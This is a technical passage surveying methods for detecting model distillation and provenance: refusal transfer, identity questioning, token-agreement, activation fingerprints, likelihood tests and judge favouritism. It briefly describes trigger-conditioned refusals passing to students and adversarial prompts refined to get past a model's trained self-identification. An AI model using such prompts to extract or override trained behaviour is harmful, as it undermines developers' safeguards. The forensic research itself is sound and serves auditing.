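Whether students pick up a teacher's refusal habit also depends on the form of training. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any prompt containing a trigger, which they did at least 99% of the time. They then trained students from the same model families on the teachers' answers to ordinary prompts. These students refused about 1% of triggered prompts, roughly as often as before the training. When students instead learned to match the teacher's full token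 probabilities on the same ordinary prompts, they refused 57.5% of triggered prompts on average, and 85.5% in the strongest case. The probabilities probably carry faint signs of the refusal habit that never appear in the sampled text. An outside developer who buys answers from a commercial service would usually get only the text.

In *SafeSteer* (2026), a less artificial kind of over-refusal also failed to transfer. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its student did not. The method aims to pass on only the useful part of the teacher's caution, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary training.

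A teacher's values may leave a trace in a student even where its refusals don't. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people and one less. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the resulting text contained no harmful requests or refusals. Tang and Yen trained students from other model families on this text, then gave them workplace dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by risking harm to someone. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harm in 52% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28% after learning from the other. Leaving out of training the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have continued differently closed 59% of Granite's gap.

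The students' scores on two standard refusal tests showed no consistent effect of the teacher. This doesn't prove that refusals fail to transfer, because the two teachers hardly differed on these tests themselves. They complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of the harmful requests in one test, and both complied with 31% in the other. The positive result was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model and almost vanished in Granite. Dilemmas still look like promising probes, although two real candidates will seldom differ as much as teachers deliberately pushed in opposite directions.

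*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training students on a teacher's answers to harmless tasks made them comply with more harmful requests. A suspect that refuses less for this reason will agree more often with any permissive candidate, whoever taught it. The auditor therefore needs some controls trained by teachers other than A, as well as models that had no teacher.

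### Asking a model who it is

A student model sometimes identifies itself as its teacher. A few sentences like "I am Claude" in the training text may be enough to cause this, though users have often taken such a reply as evidence of which model taught it.

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used automatically refined adversarial prompts to get past a model's trained answer, then had another model check the replies for false claims. Among the 2024 models, GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious replies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude, whereas the open Qwen 2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT.

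A developer can easily suppress replies in which a model names itself as another model. Lee and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, before its training as an assistant, did this in about 21% of attempts, compared with 0.1% for the finished assistant. For Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 29% and 8%. They interpret the high rates in base models as a sign of distillation, but a model can also pick up another model's name, like its style, from web pages.

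*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) repeated the exercise with 16 newer models, embedding the question in stories, puzzles or images and asking follow-up questions when a model was evasive. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%, with the highest rate for MiniMax-M2.5. The rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between two successive Qwen models. Yet the ATLAS style test matched Kimi K2.6's writing with Claude. Its developer may have corrected what the model says about itself without changing the source of its training text.

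A single false claim is therefore poor evidence. The auditor should ask the question many times, without mentioning A in the prompt, and compare how often the suspect and the controls name A. If A is famous, models with no link to it may also name it when pressed to guess.

### Agreement on the next token

Constructed prompts can produce much stronger matches, but they usually detect descent from the same weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) bases its test on the observation that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's small choices unchanged.

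The tester draws a set of short random prompts and avoids those with an obvious continuation, such as "To be or not to". The tester gives every model the same prompts and records only each model's most probable next token. The similarity of two models is the fraction of prompts on which these tokens match.

The tester checks whether the suspect agrees with A more than it agrees with any control, whereas the auditor in the refusal example checked whether the suspect agreed with A more than the controls did. Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the suspect matches A 52% of the time and three controls 45%, 46% and 47% of the time. A z-test for the difference between two proportions gives one-sided p-values of about 0.0009, 0.004 and 0.013. The Holm–Bonferroni method sorts these from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05. The tester reports that the suspect descends from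 A only if all three pass, as they do here.

When there are several candidates, the tester first finds which candidate or control is most similar to the suspect. If it is a control, the test ends with "none". Otherwise, the tester compares that candidate with every other model in the same way. The test is therefore open-set, provided that the controls are good.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 public models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the parents it reported were correct (precision), and it found 80 to 90% of the real parent–child links (recall). The true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases on one collection and 89% on the other, so the test was finding nearly all the links it could.

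On the collection of smaller models, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. As with style classifiers, more data reduces only random error, so with enough prompts the test begins to misclassify unrelated models as relatives when they really do behave alike.

The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls picked at random, precision was 55% on the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% on the more varied one. Two coding models will agree with each other more than with four general-purpose controls, whether or not the two are related.

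### Multiple-choice questions and nonsense prompts

Nikolić and colleagues' test needs the suspect's next token after a raw prompt, but a chat service normally wraps the user's words in a template first. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) measured the effect of this in *STEMMA*, which is unrelated to Krishna and Jain's method of the same name. The next-token test had an AUC of 0.988 when they used raw prompts throughout, but 0.556, hardly better than guessing, when they queried each model through its recommended interface.

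One method uses multiple-choice questions, so that differences in phrasing don't affect the comparison. The tester starts with 3,000 exam questions and keeps 40 for which the candidate chooses a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom chooses. The candidate must prefer that answer by a clear margin and still choose it when the options are reordered. Correct answers are poor evidence because most capable models share them.

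In one example with Qwen-2.5-7B as the candidate, its instruction-tuned version matched its answers on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while an unrelated Qwen model matched on 10. On 40 random questions, the two models matched on 32 and 21. Across 770 pairs of models, Zhang and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.967 and identified 87.8% of the related models while misidentifying 1% of the unrelated ones as related. The test still worked when they changed the system prompt or the sampling settings.

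Shared mistakes might in principle also reveal a teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that distillation passes on a teacher's errors disproportionately. But Zhang and colleagues measured how well their test recognises lineage, and its accuracy for teachers that share no weights with the student is unknown.

In *RAFP*, Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025) used prompts that no user would type. The tester starts from a string of random, very improbable tokens and records the candidate's answer. An optimisation procedure then swaps tokens in the prompt until the candidate gives that answer reliably. Fine-tuning data contains almost nothing like these strings, so later training barely affects the answer. After fine-tuning on five datasets, models derived from four base models still gave between 93% and 100% of the expected answers.

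Results varied more on models released by other developers. Nine derivatives of Llama 2 7B reproduced between 20% and 100% of the answers, while five unrelated models reproduced none. The prompts look like nonsense, so a filter set to let 95% of normal prompts through rejected all of them. Making the prompts more natural cut rejections to 20%, but then only 80% of the answers survived fine-tuning. Tsai and colleagues also say that distillation can weaken or erase the fingerprint.

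### A refusal fingerprint inside the network

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, detected whether one model descends from another by comparing their activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, rather than their refusals. For each layer, they subtracted the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones to get a direction called the refusal vector. They averaged these vectors over the middle layers and compared models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones.

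The fingerprint identified the right base family for all 76 derivative models in the test. Independently trained models had similarity scores below 0.1. Models whose refusals had been deliberately removed still scored about 0.5, so the fingerprint can survive changes that would make comparing visible refusals useless.

The measurement needs access to the model's internals, despite the word "behavioral" in the title, so an auditor can't calculate a refusal vector from chat replies alone. Xu and Sheng propose a cryptographic proof that would let an outsider check a fingerprint without seeing the weights, but whoever holds the weights would still have to compute it, and a suspect model's developer could decline.

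| Test | Access to the candidate | Access to the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Most probable next token | Most probable next token, preferably without a chat template |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scores for possible next tokens | Generated text |
| Tsai and colleagues | Weights, to build the prompts | Generated text |
| Xu and Sheng | Internal activations | Internal activations |

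### The same weights or the same teacher

A model's descent and its teacher are separate findings, as DeepSeek's small models show. DeepSeek made one of them by training a Qwen model on R1's text and another by training a Llama model on it. Both had the same teacher, but a working descent test should match the first with Qwen and the second with Llama. Xu and Sheng's measurements fit this. The Llama-based student had similarities of 0.53 to 0.63 with four other derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B, lower than usual but far above the level for unrelated models.

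A positive result can therefore show that a developer built on somebody's open weights, though shared ancestry can cause errors. The developer may still have trained on A's answers if the result is negative. If A is a commercial assistant whose weights have never left its owner's servers, the auditor should expect a negative result even if A wrote every example in the suspect's training set. Only A's owner normally has the access needed to build the last three tests in the table.

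The descent tests can still help the auditor find a teacher. If they show that the suspect began as a particular open model, the auditor can download that model and use it as the reference model to measure what later training changed.

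## Comparing likelihoods with an earlier checkpoint

An auditor with access to log-likelihoods can measure the probability that the suspect model assigns to text written by candidate A. If the suspect trained on A's answers, that probability should have increased. To measure the change, the auditor also needs a reference model, ideally the suspect's checkpoint from just before that training.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test on this comparison in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. Sewon Min, the paper's last author, leads a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI, the research institute Ai2 and Apple supported the work with gifts. OpenAI has an interest in the results because it accuses DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models and made one of the models tested.

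### How the score works

The auditor gives every candidate the same prompts and computes the loss (negative log-likelihood per token) of each answer under both the reference model and the suspect. A lower loss means the text is more probable under that model. Each candidate's score is the average drop in loss from the reference model to the suspect, and the candidate with the largest drop is the best match.

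| Text written by | Loss under the reference model | Loss under the suspect model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Teacher B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Teacher D | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

In this invented example, the drop in loss from the reference model to the suspect points to A, because loss fell by 0.25 on A's text and by only 0.08 on B's. The suspect gives a typical token of A's text a probability of about 43%, up from 33%, and a typical token of B's text about 54%, up from 50%. An auditor who looked only at the suspect would pick B, because B's text has the lowest loss, but it already had the lowest loss under the reference model. Raw likelihood favours whichever candidate writes most predictably. B may write short sentences under standard headings and repeat the question before answering it, which makes its text easy for almost any language model to predict.

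B's loss falls a little even though B didn't teach the suspect, because training on A's answers to mathematics problems teaches the suspect some notation and layout that B also uses. A drop is therefore not evidence by itself, and the auditor has to compare the candidates' drops.

The method adapts membership inference, which tests whether a particular passage was in a model's training data. The auditor doesn't need any of the passages the suspect trained on, because training on some of A's answers also makes A's other answers more probable. The auditor also needs only text from A, not access to its internals. The suspect and the reference model must both return likelihoods for text the auditor chooses, so in practice both usually have open weights.

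### Results with known teachers

Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models: Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, Gemma 3 4B, and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Each student learned from about 1,000 answers by one teacher (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-8B or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B). The questions came from either OpenMathInstruct-2 or s1, two mainly mathematical collections. Of the 24 students, they kept the 19 whose mathematics scores had improved. The candidate teachers also included Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of the students. They tested each student on the collection it hadn't trained on, and cut all the teachers' text to 2,048 tokens so that its length wouldn't identify the teacher.

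The drop in loss identified the right teacher for all 19 students, where guessing would be right a quarter of the time. It still did so when the test questions were about programming instead of mathematics. Raw likelihood under the suspect was right for only two of the 19 on the mathematics questions, which is worse than guessing. Measuring how probable each candidate makes the student's text, as Wadhwa and colleagues did, was right for nine: all seven of Llama's students and two of Qwen's six, but none of GPT-OSS's six. Measures of text similarity did about as badly.

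This test can identify a student's teacher after very little training on the teacher's text. Rawat and colleagues saved a copy of one Qwen student after every 16 training examples and ran the test on each copy. After 32 examples, the test already ranked the right teacher first for each of the three teachers. A single small update was enough, because training starts at a learning rate close to zero and the first 16 examples had left the student unchanged.

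They then tested seven publicly released models whose teacher was DeepSeek-R1. Six were DeepSeek's small distilled models, and the seventh was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had trained on R1's answers. The ten candidates included R1, OpenAI's o1 and o3, three Claude models and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. The test picked R1 for all seven models with both collections of questions. None of these models had been trained with the test in mind, but a procedure that always picked R1 would also have scored seven out of seven. The controlled students, which had three different teachers, are better evidence that the method can tell teachers apart.

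The s1 result for s1.1-32B is also easier to get than it looks. According to *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), that model's training data contains every s1 test question with an answer from R1. The OpenMathInstruct-2 result doesn't have this problem.

Jang and colleagues propose a competing test that uses only text, so they have some interest in finding weaknesses in the likelihood method, but one of their results strongly favours it. They repeated the test on the seven models with six more candidates for each, all of them other students of R1 that write much like both R1 and the suspect. Each text-only method, including their own, now picked R1 for only one of the seven models, while the likelihood method picked it for six. Knowing what the suspect was like before training helped to distinguish the teacher from models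 that merely resemble it.

An auditor who has only text can also use a reference model. Rawat and colleagues tested one measure of shared word sequences on the released models. It identified the teacher in 33% of cases when they applied it to the suspect's text alone, and in 100% when they measured how much the suspect's overlap exceeded the reference model's.

### When the test picks the wrong teacher

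The auditor's sample of A's writing may not resemble the text that A wrote for the student. Rawat and colleagues trained four students on answers that Llama 3.3 70B wrote with a specialised prompt, which greatly changes its usual style. They then tested the students with Llama's ordinary answers, as an auditor who didn't know about the prompt would have to. The test identified the teacher for two of the four students. When they showed each candidate a few of the student's own answers as examples to follow, the candidates wrote more like the student, and the test was right for three of the four. Developers who collect answers at scale commonly use special instructions, so this problem is likely to arise in practice.

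The wrong reference model can reduce accuracy to zero. When the student started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and its teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, the test was always right if the reference was that starting model or Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a larger model also trained as an assistant. It was always wrong if the reference was either model's base version, which had not been trained as an assistant. With Llama 3.3 70B as the teacher, all four references worked.

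In the worked example, suppose that training as an assistant had earlier lowered the loss by 0.30 on B's polished text and by 0.05 on A's. An auditor who used the base version as the reference would add these drops to the later ones, get 0.38 for B and 0.30 for A, and wrongly pick B. This happens because the score includes the effects of all training between the reference and the suspect, even training unrelated to either candidate.

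The likelihood test can also miss the teacher if the reference model has already learned from it. Jang and colleagues tested twelve models that various groups had made by further training two of R1's students, mostly with reinforcement learning and without new text from R1. On mathematics questions, the test picked R1 for all twelve when the reference was the original Qwen model from before the distillation, but for only three when it was R1's student, because the comparison then measured only the later training. An auditor who finds an "earlier version" on the developer's page may not know whether it predates the distillation.

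If a student has had two teachers in succession, the likelihood test tends to identify the later one. Jang and colleagues took 18 students of one teacher and trained each on 1,000 answers from another, keeping the original base model as the reference. The test identified the second teacher for 11 students after the first 100 answers, and for 14 both after 250 and after all 1,000.

The topic of the questions mattered much more in this outside test than in the original one. When everyday requests and conversation replaced mathematics, the likelihood test picked R1 for none of the twelve models on one collection and for four on the other, even with the right reference. Adding questions didn't help, because the averages favoured the wrong candidates. R1's students had learned mainly to reason at length, and the Qwen models they started from specialised in mathematics. Later training may therefore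 have made ordinary conversational text from every candidate more probable, which obscured R1's influence. Jang and colleagues' own test picked R1 for all twelve models on both collections. An auditor should choose questions close to what the developer probably asked the teacher, and be suspicious of a result that changes with the topic.

### Teachers that hide their reasoning

In practice, the test fails most seriously when the auditor can't see the teacher's reasoning. Models like R1 write a long chain of reasoning before their final answer. When Rawat and colleagues repeated the test on the released models using only R1's final answers, accuracy fell from 100% to zero.

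Text length helps to explain this. R1's responses to the s1 questions average about 5,100 words, but the final answers average only 284. Once a response is cut to 2,048 tokens, almost everything left is reasoning. R1's students had trained on its reasoning and answers together, so most of what they learned to imitate was reasoning. Without the reasoning, an R1 answer reads much like a solution from any other assistant.

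R1 publishes its reasoning, but commercial reasoning models usually hide theirs or show only a summary. An outside auditor who has only the answers can't rule out such a model as a teacher just because it scores badly. The model's owner has the full reasoning and could run a fairer test, but others could check the result only if the owner released that reasoning.

Final answers can sometimes work despite this failure. Llama 3.3 70B writes no separate reasoning, and the test identified all of its students when their training had used ordinary prompts. The auditor needs the kind of text that the student learned from. If a developer could buy only A's visible answers, an auditor can buy the same kind of text, though a student trained only on those answers may learn fewer of A's habits from each response.

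### Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher

To allow for the answer "none of these", Rawat and colleagues looked at the margin, which is the winner's score minus the runner-up's. In the worked example, A's margin over B is 0.17. If A weren't in the candidate set, B would beat D by 0.05. A threshold between those two values would accept A in the first case and reject B in the second.

They looked for a general threshold by testing every student twice, once with its teacher among the candidates and once with the teacher removed. With 19 students and two collections of questions, this gave 76 decisions, half of which should have been "none". The best threshold, 0.067, was right in 65 (85.5%). On the seven released models it was right in 15 of 28 (53.6%), barely better than chance. A threshold fitted to other released models was 0.176 in one case, more than twice as high. This suggests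 that the margin between wrong candidates in released models can be larger than the margin between right and wrong candidates in the controlled students.

The full detection procedure adds a paired significance test. For every question, the auditor subtracts the runner-up's score from the winner's. This cancels much of the effect of hard questions, which can raise the loss on both candidates' answers. The auditor then tests whether the average difference is reliably above the threshold, not just above zero. Suppose the differences on 200 questions have an average of 0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.5/√200, or about 0.035, so the average is 2.9 standard errors above a threshold of 0.067. The one-sided p-value is about 0.0018. The winner could have faced either of two rivals, so the correction doubles this to 0.0036.

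The procedure names a teacher only if the same candidate passes on both collections of questions. This guards against a result that depends on one set of prompts, such as a set the student trained on. It named R1 for six of the seven released models and no teacher for s1.1-32B. For that model, R1 was far ahead on the s1 questions, but its margin on OpenMathInstruct-2 was 0.105, below the required 0.176. When R1 was not among the candidates, the procedure named no teacher for any of the seven. The threshold for each model came from the other released models, which shared the same teacher.

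When Rawat and colleagues set the threshold using other students of the suspect's teacher, but none built on the suspect's base model, the procedure made no false detections. When they left out every student of the suspect's teacher, it named a wrong teacher for five of the 19 students whose true teacher was missing from the candidates. Four were students of GPT-OSS-120B and one was a student of Qwen3-8B. An investigator will usually be in this second situation, because few people have a collection of known students of a proprietary model.

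Jang and colleagues rebuilt the mathematics experiment and got worse results. They also trained 19 new students on conversation.

| Outcome | Rawat and colleagues, mathematics | Jang and colleagues, mathematics | Jang and colleagues, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True teacher available and detected | 13 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| True teacher missing, a wrong one reported (threshold set with its other students) | 0 of 19 | 3 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
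| True teacher missing, a wrong one reported (threshold set without its students) | 5 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 12 of 19 |

All six missed detections in the original experiment were students of Llama 3.3 70B. The ranking put Llama first every time, but its margin cleared the threshold for only one of the seven students. Reasoning teachers write distinctive text and leave larger margins than an ordinary assistant like Llama. A threshold high enough for reasoning teachers misses the ordinary assistant's students, and a lower one accepts wrong candidates when a reasoning teacher is missing from the list.

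Very small p-values don't solve this. In Jang and colleagues' version, a wrong candidate had a corrected p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁶⁰ on one collection of questions. That candidate really was ahead of the runner-up by more than the threshold, but such a lead doesn't prove that a candidate is the teacher. With an unseen teacher, the original procedure reported a teacher for 13 of 19 students when the true one was available and for five of 19 when it wasn't. A detection is therefore only about 2.6 times as likely when the true teacher is available, and how much an auditor should believe it also depends on how plausible the link was beforehand.

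All of these students had a teacher. Removing that teacher from the list tests whether the procedure can detect that the correct one is missing, but not how often it would wrongly identify a teacher for a model that had never trained on another model's answers.

### Training comparison models for the purpose

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, address that gap for one named teacher. They train two groups of comparison models from the same starting point, instead of using an earlier version of the suspect model. For the same set of questions, one group learns from the teacher's reasoning and the other from reference answers that the teacher didn't write.

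For each question, the auditor measures the average log-likelihood that each comparison model gives to the teacher's reasoning, then fits one normal curve to the results from distilled models and another to the results from the rest. The suspect's result is evidence for distillation if it is more probable under the first curve than the second. The auditor takes the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities and adds it up over all the questions. In Chen and Du's experiment, one question separated the groups with an AUC of only 0.67, but the sum over 500 questions separated them perfectly.

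The p-value comes from ranking the suspect among the models that had no contact with the teacher, as with control models in a style test. If m of M such models score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is (1 + m)/(M + 1). If none of 50 models scores as high, it is 1/51, or about 0.02. Asking more questions can't lower it below that. Adding comparison models could, but training them would be expensive if the suspect were a frontier model.

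With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Llama 3.2 3B as the starting point, the method detected every student and flagged no independently trained model. But the test relied on detailed knowledge of how the models under test had been trained. The comparison models shared their training questions, base model and training procedure. Chen and Du imagine a teacher's owner getting the questions from account records. Anthropic says it has such records, though they wouldn't include a developer's training settings.

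The second comparison group also contains no students of other teachers. A suspect that learned from a different reasoning model might look more like the first group than the second, simply because the suspect and the first group both learned to write long reasoning. Before concluding that the suspect learned from A specifically, an auditor would also want comparison models taught by B and D.

### The unusual characters of o1 and o3

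Rawat and colleagues also found a trace specific to OpenAI's o1 and o3, which hide their full reasoning. These models often use characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 characters that covers unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation. Non-ASCII characters include bullets, curly quotation marks, many mathematical symbols and unusual spaces that readers can't tell from ordinary ones. Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks* reports that the company Rumi found narrow no-break spaces in longer texts from o3 and the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI told Rumi that these were a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning" and not a deliberate watermark.

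The test uses each o1 response in two forms. One keeps the original characters, and the other replaces each non-ASCII character with a code, so that a bullet becomes "\u2022". For each form, the auditor computes the change in loss from the reference model to the suspect. The difference between the two changes is the character gap. If the suspect has learned o1's characters, the loss should fall more for the original form than for the coded one.

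Rawat and colleagues trained four small students on o1's answers and reasoning summaries. The students' gaps ranged from 0.057 to 0.073, while nine Llama and Gemma controls with no expected link to o1 had gaps from −0.073 to 0.037. The ranges don't overlap, but three of the controls had gaps significantly above zero, so the auditor has to judge the size of the gap as well as its p-value. Four students and 100 questions are also a small sample for setting a general threshold.

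A developer could easily remove the signal by automatically replacing unusual characters before training. Like a writing style, the signal can also come from chatbot text on web pages, or from training on scientific writing, which contains many of the same mathematical symbols.

### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three cases where the developer had not named a teacher. They call these results preliminary, and the quality of the reference model varies greatly from case to case.

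| Suspect model | Main reference model | Highest-ranked candidates | Character gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview | 0.83 |

The evidence is strongest for QwQ-32B. Its reference model, the preview, is an earlier reasoning model of the same series and size. R1 ranked first on both collections of questions, well ahead of the next candidate. The dates also fit, because DeepSeek released R1 after Alibaba released the preview in November 2024 and before it released QwQ-32B in March 2025.

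But several of the other candidates, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, came out after QwQ-32B and so can't have taught it, though they are useful as accidental controls. The only candidates already on general release were R1, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and of these only R1 showed long, complete reasoning. If Alibaba used reinforcement learning to make QwQ-32B reason at greater length, that training might have made R1's text more probable than the others' without any copying. A better test would include other reasoning models from the same months, as well as control models whose developers had trained them to reason without R1's text.

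If Alibaba used R1's outputs, it probably broke no rule, because DeepSeek's licence for R1 allows others to train models on them. The NSA, CISA and FBI make a different accusation, that Alibaba distilled US companies' models to improve its Qwen family. A match with R1 is not evidence for or against that accusation.

For DeepSeek-R1, the ranking put o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview near the top. Both were available before R1, and the result is consistent with the US agencies' accusation that DeepSeek used American models to train it. But DeepSeek-MoE-16B is a poor reference model. It is a much smaller base model from a year earlier, so the comparison also reflects a year of new training data, a far larger network, and training as an assistant and in reasoning. In the Llama experiment, using a base model as the reference for a chat model was enough to reduce accuracy to zero. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which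 DeepSeek built R1 from, would isolate R1's own training much better.

R1's character gap of 0.94 is 13 times the largest gap among the known students of o1. R1 might have learned much more of o1's text than they did, but a distant reference model could also inflate the gap. The controls were mostly compared with the previous generation of the same series. A fair control for R1 would be another large reasoning model measured against a small base model from a year earlier.

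In the published peer review of their 2025 Nature article on R1, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had trained on web pages, which include text written by other AI systems. R1 could have picked up some of o1's habits that way, and the likelihood test can't distinguish this from direct collection of o1's outputs.

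The GPT-OSS result is the weakest. No suitable earlier model from the same series was available, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. They included the case mainly to show what happens without a good reference. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest, but almost any modern reasoning model's text would have become far more probable since GPT-2. When they used the smaller GPT-OSS-20B as the reference instead, GPT-OSS-120B's character gap fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Much of the gap's size therefore depends on the choice of reference, and GPT-OSS-20B isn't an earlier checkpoint either, since it was released at the same time.

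OpenAI's o1 ranked low, although it is an obvious possible teacher for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model. The test could use only summaries of o1's reasoning, which would lower its score even if GPT-OSS had trained on the full text. R1's high rank could therefore reflect o1's influence on both R1 and GPT-OSS. Their reasoning would then look alike even though neither had learned from the other, and R1 would score higher than o1 simply because R1's reasoning is public.

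## Using a judge's favouritism as evidence

A likelihood test detects traces of text that a candidate wrote, so it can detect little if the candidate only picked winners, as model B may have done. Another approach is to have each candidate judge the suspect model's answers. Language models often rate answers like their own more highly than other judges do, and they can also favour answers from models trained on their text. If B rates the suspect's answers unusually highly for their quality, B may have helped to train the suspect.

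### The preference leakage score

Preference leakage is a judge's favouritism towards students trained on text from that judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Preference Leakage*, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges.

Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers separately, producing six students. They used base models because a model already trained as an assistant might have learned from some other model's text. The students then answered 500 hard questions from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 805 from AlpacaEval 2.0. The judges compared two students at a time, both trained from the same base model.

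Suppose student A learned from judge A's text and student B from judge B's. The preference leakage score is

½ × [ (W(A) − M(A)) / M(A) + (W(B) − M(B)) / M(B) ].

Here W(A) is student A's win rate under its own teacher, judge A. M(A) is the average of student A's win rates under the two judges. W(B) and M(B) are the same quantities for student B.

Say student A wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher, judge A, and 45% under student B's teacher, judge B. If there are no ties, student B wins 40% under judge A and 55% under judge B. Student A's average is 52.5%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 7.5 points higher, which is 14.3% of the average. Student B's average is 47.5%, and its win rate under its own teacher is also 7.5 points higher, or 15.8% of the average. The score is the mean of these two percentages, about 15%. When the students are roughly equal, the score is close to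 the gap between the same student's win rates under the two judges, here 60 minus 45, or 15 points.

Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students doesn't produce a positive score by itself. But the score can't show which judge is biased, because student A's gain under judge A always equals student B's gain under judge B. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Measured against the human verdicts, Gemini favoured its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

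A difference in the judges' skill can also affect the score. Suppose that student A deserves to win 60% of the time, judge A is accurate, and judge B is so inaccurate that each student wins 50% of the time. The score is then about 10%, although neither judge has a favourite. If the judges swap accuracy levels, the score is about −10%.

### Which judges favoured their students

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge. The scores below are averages over the two benchmarks.

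| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The scores for GPT-4o with Gemini and for Llama with Gemini show clear favour for both base models, while those for GPT-4o with Llama are near zero. When Li and colleagues resampled the Arena-Hard questions to estimate the effect of chance, the scores for the first two pairs were significantly above zero for both base models, and the score for the third was not significant for either.

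The score depends heavily on the test. With the Mistral students, rewording the judges' instructions raised the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%. Scores were also higher for writing and programming questions than for mathematics, where judging depends less on taste. An auditor looking for favouritism should therefore use open-ended questions, although the likelihood test worked best on mathematics.

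### How the score depends on the training

Li and colleagues used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini to test judges that were less closely related to the training text.

| Who wrote the student's training text | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, answering the same prompts it had trained on | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, answering different prompts | 22.3% |
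| A model from the judge's own series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the judge's developer | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers generated the training text for a new Mistral model, so none of that text came directly from GPT-4o. GPT-4o favoured the new model almost as much as it favoured its direct student. In the last two rows, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash were still the teachers, but Li and colleagues replaced the judges, first with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro and then with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

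The form of training matters just as much. A test of training on verdicts used DPO on a model fine-tuned on human writing, with GPT-4o or Gemini choosing between two answers to each prompt. The score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning on the teachers' text. On AlpacaEval alone it was 2.7%. If two judges disagree on about 30% of 805 questions, chance typically moves the gap between them by about two points, so 2.7% is weak evidence of favouritism. Putting four of a teacher's answers in the prompt, without changing the student's weights, gave a score of −2.7%.

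Favouritism is strongest in students that trained on the judge's text, which other tests can already examine. This makes it less useful to an auditor who suspects that B supplied only verdicts, and who therefore needs a test that doesn't require B's text.

Mixing in other training data weakens the effect too. Li and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the teacher's share from 10% to 70%, filling the rest with human writing or answers from various other models. The score rose with the teacher's share, with no clear threshold below which the favouritism disappeared.

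### Favour without recognition

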